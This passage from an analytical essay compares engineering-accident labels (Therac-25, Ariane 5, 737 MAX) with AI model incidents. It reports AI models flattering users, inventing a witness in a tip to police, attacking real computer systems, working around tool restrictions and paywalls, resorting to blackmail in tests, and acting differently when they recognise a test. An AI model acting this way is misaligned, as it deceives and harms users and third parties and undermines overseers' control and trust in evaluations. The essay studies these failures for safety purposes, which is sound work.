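One objection to saying that no component failed is that it can excuse poor workmanship by implying that nobody wrote bad code. Leveson and Turner clearly think the Therac-25 had bad code, and they list basic practices that AECL apparently violated, such as documenting the software, keeping the design simple and testing each module. Careless work continued during the repairs. In 1987 an FDA reviewer noticed that AECL's test results seemed to prove that the correction for the Tyler error did not work. A technician had filled in the form incorrectly, and nobody at AECL had caught the mistake before sending it. A machine with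 interlocks still needs competent programming, because if it relies on the interlocks every week, it has lost one of its layers of protection.

The label can also draw attention away from a small local repair. AECL corrected the two known errors with small changes to the code. Neither change made the Therac-25 safe, but each removed a known way it could kill people. The wider repairs were slow. AECL expected to finish the hardware changes from its safety analysis in mid-1989, three years after the Tyler overdoses, and the deadline for the MAX retrofit is 2029. When the full repair takes years, people need a local repair or an order to stop using the machine in the meantime. Regulators gave such orders for the Therac-25 in February 1987 and for the 737 MAX in March 2019.

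A third danger is that so many organisations share responsibility that none of them takes it. If an accident has nine contributing factors and no failed component, each organisation can blame the factors it didn't contribute. Something like this happened before the Ariane 5 flight, when the partners jointly left variables unprotected. The board's demand for clear authority suggests that it saw shared responsibility as both a cause of the loss and an awkward result of the investigation.

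Defenders of the label can reply that finding causes and assigning blame are separate tasks. Leveson and Turner wrote that they wanted to help others learn, not to criticise the manufacturer "or anyone else". The international rules for investigating air accidents, Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, likewise make prevention the only purpose of an investigation. This is sensible because witnesses who fear punishment may hide what investigators need to know.

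The reply answers part of the third objection, because a court can hold someone responsible even if the investigators name no one. It does not answer the other two, since investigators could still miss a cause, such as careless programming, or a repair, such as a one-line correction. Nor can investigators leave every question of responsibility to the courts, because to recommend a repair they have to say who should make it. After the MAX crashes, repair also meant reassigning work. In 2019 the FAA took back from Boeing the job of issuing airworthiness certificates for the aircraft, though it has since allowed the company to resume issuing them.

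### Manufacturing defects and design defects

American courts have had to make similar distinctions to decide who pays. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), a summary of the law that many state courts draw on, defines a manufacturing defect as one where the product "departs from its intended design even though all possible care was exercised" in making it. A product has a design defect when a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and omitting it made the product not reasonably safe. Inadequate instructions or warnings are a separate kind of defect.

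A manufacturing defect is close to what engineers call a nonconformance. A design defect requires no nonconformance, so a manufacturer can owe damages even if every part met its specification. "No component failed" is not in itself a defence, though it can make a claim harder to win. A person injured by a manufacturing defect does not have to show that the maker was careless, but under the Restatement a person injured by a design usually has to show that a better one was available.

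Coding errors fit this division badly. Like a manufacturing defect, the Tyler error departed from what the programmer intended, but the typical manufacturing defect is one bad item from a sound production line, and every Therac-25 had the same code. The 737 MAX display software is similarly hard to classify because it departed from the approved design on most of the fleet. MCAS is easier to classify because its code did what Boeing had specified, and a reasonable alternative, using both sensors, was available on the same aircraft.

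Families of the Ethiopian 302 victims made design central to their claims. In March 2019 the family of Jackson Musoni, a Rwandan passenger, sued Boeing in Chicago, alleging that it had defectively designed the automated flight control system. In April the family of Samya Stumo, an American passenger, sued both Boeing and Rosemount Aerospace, which made the angle-of-attack sensor. The second suit left open the possibility that a part was to blame.

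In a November 2021 agreement with the families, Boeing admitted that it had produced an aircraft with an unsafe condition and that this condition was a proximate cause of their losses, meaning one close enough in law to make Boeing liable. The families gave up their claims for punitive damages. According to press reports, Boeing accepted sole liability, with none falling on the pilots or its suppliers.

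Boeing's admission was about the aircraft as a whole, so nobody had to decide whether the sensor or MCAS had failed. Boeing made it more than a year before the Ethiopian and American investigators published conflicting findings about what had happened to the sensor. Because the parties agreed, no court ruled on whether the defect was in design or manufacture.

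## What the labels do when the component is a trained AI model

In all three accidents a person had written the code, so investigators could look for signs of what that person meant it to do. Nobody writes the behaviour of a large AI model this way. A language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a program containing billions of numbers. Its developer runs a procedure that adjusts the numbers until the program predicts text well, then trains it further by rewarding some answers over others. The finished model can misbehave even if every line of human-written code is correct. We have to decide what the model's specification is before we can say whether it departed from it.

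### Four candidates for a model's specification

At least four things could count as the statement of what a model must do:

- the training objective, which is the rule that scores the model's answers during training
- the developer's published statement of intended behaviour, such as OpenAI's Model Spec
- the instructions that someone gives the model for a particular task
- what the developer owes to users and the public, such as honest advice

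The training objective fits the definition of a specification most literally, because the training procedure works from it. But it is an odd specification, since it has no pass mark. Boeing's test for the angle-of-attack sensor had a tolerance, whereas a training objective only ranks answers, so we can say that it favoured a behaviour but not that the behaviour met it.

A published statement is harder to apply, though it is easier to read. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* describes the values and behaviour the company intends for its Claude models. Anthropic uses the document in training and calls it the final authority on its vision for Claude, but warns that the model's behaviour might not always conform to it.

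The developer's obligations to the public are requirements in Jackson's sense, because they describe effects in the world. They belong on the list because people often have them in mind when they say that a model failed.

One behaviour can satisfy the training objective and violate the published statement. Suppose a user shows a model a weak business plan. A candid answer scores 0.3 points more than a flattering one on the developer's main reward signal. The developer is considering two new signals, one based on users' ratings and the other on which of two answers users prefer. Each favours the flattering answer by 0.5 points.

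| Weight of main signal | Weight of ratings | Weight of preferences | Candid answer's advantage | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | Candour |
| 75% | 25% | 0 | 0.10 | Candour |
| 75% | 0 | 25% | 0.10 | Candour |
| 50% | 25% | 25% | −0.10 | Flattery |

Adding either new signal alone is harmless, but if the developer adds both, training will push the model towards flattery, even if the published statement forbids it. As with the tank's sensor and valve, someone has to work out the effect on the whole system.

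### How existing schemes sort these problems

AI researchers already have words for this mismatch. *Building safe artificial intelligence* (2018), by Ortega, Maini and DeepMind's safety team, divides AI safety into specification, robustness and assurance. Robustness means staying within safe limits when conditions change, and assurance means being able to monitor and control a system in use.

They distinguished three kinds of specification: the ideal specification (what people wish for), the design specification (what the builders actually use, such as a reward function) and the revealed specification (the goal that best describes what the system does). In their example, a boat-racing game, players wish to finish first but score points by hitting targets along the course. A trained program drove in circles, hitting the same targets as they reappeared, and never finished. It followed the design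 specification but violated the ideal one.

In this vocabulary, a system always has a revealed specification and always conforms to it. The claim that an AI system "did what it was specified to do" could therefore be a finding or a tautology, depending on which specification is meant.

Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, showed that a system can learn a wrong goal from a correct specification and pursue it competently, which they call goal misgeneralisation. They trained a program to visit coloured spheres in the right order, alongside an expert partner who already knew the order. The program learned to follow its partner. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the program followed that one too, although it was losing points. The reward had always been for the correct order, but during training, following the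 partner scored just as well as learning the order.

Later work has found causes in parts of training that nobody thought of as setting a goal. In tests, Claude models resorted to blackmail, though nobody had instructed them to or designed a reward function to encourage it. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* quotes Anthropic's view that the behaviour originally came from internet text portraying AI as evil and bent on self-preservation.

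The goal that a model infers also affects how it performs in tests. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but naming the test's correct objective and naming a wrong one moved the scores substantially in opposite directions. A model may therefore score low because it misunderstood the purpose of the test, not only because it behaves badly.

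Governments' schemes are broader. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by an expert panel led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malfunctions include both unreliable answers and loss of control, in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control. A system that escaped control might be working very well toward its own goals, so "malfunction" here roughly means harm that nobody intended and doesn't imply that a component departed from a specification.

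The EU's AI Act (2024) defines a serious incident as an "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Because the definition includes the word "incident", a company can't avoid reporting a death by arguing that its system worked as designed. The European Commission's draft guidance of September 2025 also covers harm that results from a human decision based on the system's output, as when a system misreads a scan and a doctor relies on the result.

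### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. It later published an account of the incident, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), and the software developer Simon Willison wrote on his blog the same day that it reminded him of a good report on a service outage, except that the incident was "an AI personality bug".

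OpenAI built its updates by testing many small adjustments separately and then combining them. This update changed how the model used feedback, memory and recent data, and each change had looked beneficial alone. One added a reward signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. That mechanism is plausible but unproven.

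OpenAI then tested the combined model. It did well on the company's standard test sets, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well. The update therefore passed the checks that produced numbers, but it did not clearly pass the expert testers' review.

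The trial with users was also a poor safeguard against this fault. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal that had probably pushed the model towards flattery in training. The trial was therefore likely to go wrong for the same reason as the training, just as Ariane 5's backup unit went wrong for the same reason as the main unit.

Whether the model conformed depends on which specification we choose. If we choose the set of reward signals, GPT-4o conformed, like the calculator whose specification told the programmer to cut off digits. In its first statement, copied to its community forum in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it "focused too much on short-term feedback", which supports this view. If we choose the Model Spec, which explicitly discourages sycophancy, the model did not conform, and Willison's word "bug" fits.

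OpenAI made the repairs in three stages. Late on Sunday 27 April it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model with every conversation, which quickly removed much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours. For the longer term, OpenAI promised in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* to refine its training techniques. Its later account described changes to the approval process: tests for sycophancy, more weight for expert testers' opinions, an optional trial phase and a rule that bad behaviour could block a release even when the numbers looked good.

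### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026 Anthropic ran an automated test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page came from a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and contained a form for tips. The model filled in the form without giving a name or contact details. It wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near a street named on the page, although the page contained no description.

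Anthropic's instructions forbade the model to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. They "did not rule out form submissions", according to the company's report, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The model therefore followed its instructions, unless a false tip counts as destructive. It arguably does, since it could waste detectives' time or cast suspicion on an innocent person.

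Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) classed such cases as submitting a sensitive form "when it should not have". If the instructions allowed forms, this "should not" must come from a broader standard, which the constitution supplies. Under the constitution, Claude should be exceptionally honest, and it is prudent for a model that suspects a test "to behave as if the consequences may be real" (quoted in cheema, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, 2026). Inventing a witness violates the standard of honesty, and sending the tip to a real police force violates the guidance on suspected tests.

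Anthropic released Haiku 4.5 in October 2025 and published the present constitution in January 2026, so the people who trained the model may not have worked from that text. The constitution is good evidence of what Anthropic wants from Claude, but it may not be a specification for Haiku 4.5 in the strict sense. Unlike the Therac-25's code, which contained some evidence of its programmer's intentions, a model's weights contain none.

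The test also lacked supervision. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its logs on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. The police heard about it nine days later and called the delay unacceptable. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) adds that the police site had marked the message as spam and never forwarded it. The spam filter was the only barrier that worked, and nobody had installed it to keep AI tests out of murder investigations.

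Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would catch such behaviour. It also began changing its training. In the terms used for the earlier repairs, it changed an interface and the part itself, and planned to change the organisation's monitoring. *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House then told AI companies to notify anyone affected by security incidents involving their models.

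The table compares the two incidents under each candidate specification.

| Standard | GPT-4o update | Philadelphia tip |
|---|---|---|
| Training objective | Probably favoured the behaviour | Unclear |
| Instructions for the task | Not at issue | Followed, unless a false tip is "destructive" |
| Developer's published statement | Violated | Violated, if it applied to this model |
| What the developer owes the public | Violated | Violated |

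The schemes described above don't settle the matter. DeepMind's team would call the GPT-4o update a specification problem, because the reward differed from what OpenAI wanted. It is not a good example of goal misgeneralisation, which requires a correct reward. The Philadelphia tip could be an example if training consistently rewarded honesty but the model learned something narrower, such as completing the form in front of it. Outsiders can't tell whether that happened without the training data.

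Both incidents are malfunctions in the broad sense of the *International AI Safety Report*. Neither is clearly a serious incident under the AI Act, because none of the harms the Act lists has been established. More recently, researchers at Anthropic defined agentic misalignment as a model pursuing its own motivation against a user's instructions. Haiku 4.5's invented testimony in the tip falls outside this definition, because the model was doing the task it had been given in a way that the instructions did not clearly prohibit.

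### The case for looking at the whole system

Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology makes the main argument for applying Leveson's ideas to AI in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022). He draws seven lessons from her work. The central one is that engineers can't make an AI system safe through technical choices about the model alone. They have to analyse hazards from end to end, including the setting in which people use the system, the people it affects and the institutions around it.

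Much AI testing concentrates on the model. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) sums up a safety evaluation as asking, "Given a specific input, did the model do the right thing?" That question tests a component, and it would not have revealed that Anthropic's web tests could reach a police form, or that nobody would notice for ten weeks.

In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) tried Leveson's method on a scenario from other researchers, who had sketched an argument that a hypothetical AI agent working inside an AI company would not leak sensitive information. Mylius mapped who controls what in that scenario, listed control actions that could be unsafe, and worked out how some of them might come about. Mylius found causes that a less structured approach might miss, and recommended the method as a complement to existing tests of models.

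This shows that STPA can produce a longer list of concerns about an AI system, but not that the list would have prevented an incident. The best comparison so far uses a real accident at a fertiliser plant. According to Leveson, an experienced team analysed the plant with HAZOP before it opened and recommended 436 actions. They missed the need to cut off a gas supply valve under certain conditions, and that omission contributed to a hydrogen fire. Another team later applied STPA without knowing about the fire. After comparing the results, the researchers mainly criticised the HAZOP for what it had not adequately considered. One plant is a small sample, and Leveson invented STPA.

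Leveson's three levels of causes help organise the Philadelphia case. The lowest level contains the events, here a false tip in police records. The middle level contains the conditions that produced those events, including instructions that allowed form submissions and a model that would make up evidence. The top level contains systemic factors, such as running tests on live websites without monitoring that could catch misbehaviour. Leveson thinks correcting the top level prevents the most accidents. Anthropic's decision to disconnect all internal evaluations fits this view, because it also protects against forms and websites that nobody has thought of.

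The GPT-4o case supports the system view even more strongly. The model could not approve its own release. People at OpenAI weighed a warning from their testers against favourable ratings and decided to go with the ratings. The company's account of why it missed the problem is mostly about that decision and the tests behind it.

Leveson's 2026 paper makes one remark about AI, which concerns human operators rather than models. Operators increasingly supervise automation instead of controlling machines directly, which makes it harder for them to know what is happening. She expects AI in process control to make it harder still.

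### When the model itself has a defect

The system view is misleading if it implies that the model was sound. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (Axios, 2026) reports that, according to the company, a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access.

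Every component in this accident seems to have worked as intended. The models attacked systems because the exercise required it, and the people who set it up supplied the false information. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reaches roughly the same conclusion, that the cause "was not a model deciding to break out".

Anthropic then tested the explanation by editing the record of an incident to make it clearer that the model, Claude Mythos 5, was not in a simulation. The model still took offensive actions, even though it acknowledged in its text a greater possibility of real harm. The false description of the environment was therefore not the whole cause. In a separate case, the UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a cybersecurity test, and the model again took unauthorised actions.

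Correcting a fault in the surroundings did not make the model harmless, which is the opposite of what the Therac-20 comparison showed. This evidence is weaker than the Therac comparison because it comes from an edited transcript rather than a new run in the real environment. Anthropic noted that the models had tried to stop the task in some of the incidents, and that it did not expect the behaviour in ordinary use.

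Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed both the system and the model. It described a failure of operational security and "two alignment issues": motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It was right to name both the system and the model, because a misconfigured network and a model that attacks strangers' computers need different repairs, and either can do damage again on its own.

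Leveson's view that software leads to losses by doing exactly what its developers intended fits MCAS but fits trained models less well. OpenAI wrote that GPT-4o reinforced negative emotions in ways the company had not intended, and nobody at Anthropic intended Claude to invent a murder witness. Developers can intend a training objective without intending the behavior that results. The claim that software accidents come mostly from bad requirements was about programs that people wrote, so we can't assume it holds for trained models.

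Like any design fault, a defect in a model is present in every copy. But it doesn't always appear under the same conditions, because developers usually set models to select words partly at random. The same prompt can produce a true answer one time and a false one the next. Failing to reproduce a fault in a model is therefore even weaker evidence that the fault is absent than it was for AECL's engineers in Tyler.

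A trained model is also harder to repair. AECL corrected the Yakima error by changing how the program set one variable. A model may have no single part that makes it fabricate a tip, so Anthropic has to retrain it and then test whether the behaviour has gone. This difficulty is a good reason to use interlocks during retraining, such as cutting off the model's internet access, but it doesn't justify describing the model as working correctly.

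Raji, Kumar, Horowitz and Selbst made a related complaint in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022). They argued that policymakers and ethicists often assume AI systems work and debate how people should use them, when many systems don't do what their makers claim. Their list of failures includes unanticipated interactions after release, but also bad design, faulty implementation and tasks that no system could perform. Analysts who start with the institutions around a model can miss that last group.

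### Would better instructions have been enough?

Calling an incident a specification problem suggests that someone should write a better specification. This seems easy for the Philadelphia tip. If the instructions had included "do not submit any form", Haiku 4.5 would probably not have sent the tip to the police.

The other cases in Anthropic's October report make this less reassuring. Claude models worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in one of their tools. Anthropic described most of the behaviour as "persistence", meaning that when a model can't complete a task as given, it works around a restriction instead of stopping. Such a model may also work around a new restriction. The tip itself fits the description poorly, because the instructions contained no clear restriction for the model to work around.

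Lynch and colleagues tested the remedy in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), an Anthropic study of models in fictional companies. When they added explicit instructions not to endanger people or exploit personal secrets, the models resorted to blackmail less often, but some still did. If Anthropic was right to trace the behaviour to stories about evil machines, we would expect this result, because the instruction would conflict with something the model had already learned.

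Instructions do matter, though. Hsu and Arnesen found that plainly stating a test's purpose could change behaviour substantially. OpenAI reduced the harm from GPT-4o within hours by changing the system prompt, faster than any retraining could have. But the new prompt was only a stopgap, and OpenAI replaced the model the next day.

If "specification" means the training objective, improving it would have helped GPT-4o more than improving the prompt. But a better objective may not be enough. In Shah and colleagues' spheres example, the reward was correct, and the defect arose because the training situations didn't distinguish the intended goal from an easier one. More varied training would address such a defect, for instance by including partners who sometimes make mistakes.

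Whichever document a developer improves, someone then has to check whether the model follows it. When Anthropic calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means, by its own account, that the model scored better on a set of tests. Those scores are hard to interpret if the model can recognise a test, a problem that doesn't arise when an engineer tests a valve. In audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, according to cheema, 43 percent of the transcripts showed internal signs that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this affected a real choice. The figure for an earlier model, Opus 5.5, was 36 percent. Anthropic published little about how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, so readers can't tell whether it makes the scores too high or too low.

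### The three accidents in writing about AI

The physicist Max Tegmark cites two of the accidents in *Life 3.0* (2017), a popular book on AI. He attributes the deaths of Therac-25 patients to buggy software that nobody had verified. This matches the record for the overdoses that investigators could explain, but does not mention the missing interlocks.

Tegmark also attributes the loss of Ariane 5 to buggy software handling a number too large for 16 bits. He is right about the number but leaves out the shutdown rule. He discusses the rocket in connection with verification (checking that a system satisfies its requirements), but checking the inertial unit against its specification would have found little wrong.

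The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, lists the Lion Air crash as incident number 3. The entry's summary correctly mentions both faulty sensor data and MCAS, the automated system that pushed the nose down. But engineers chose MCAS's rules, so it was not a trained model. Counting it as AI makes it easy to cite as a precedent for the claim that an AI system can cause a disaster while working correctly.

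The claim that no component failed appears neither in Tegmark's work nor in the database. Dobbe and Mylius, who come closest to Leveson's position, rely on her theory and method rather than on the details of the three accidents. The Therac-25 is a better precedent for a misbehaving model, because nobody could find a written specification for its software and its maker struggled to reproduce a fault in it.
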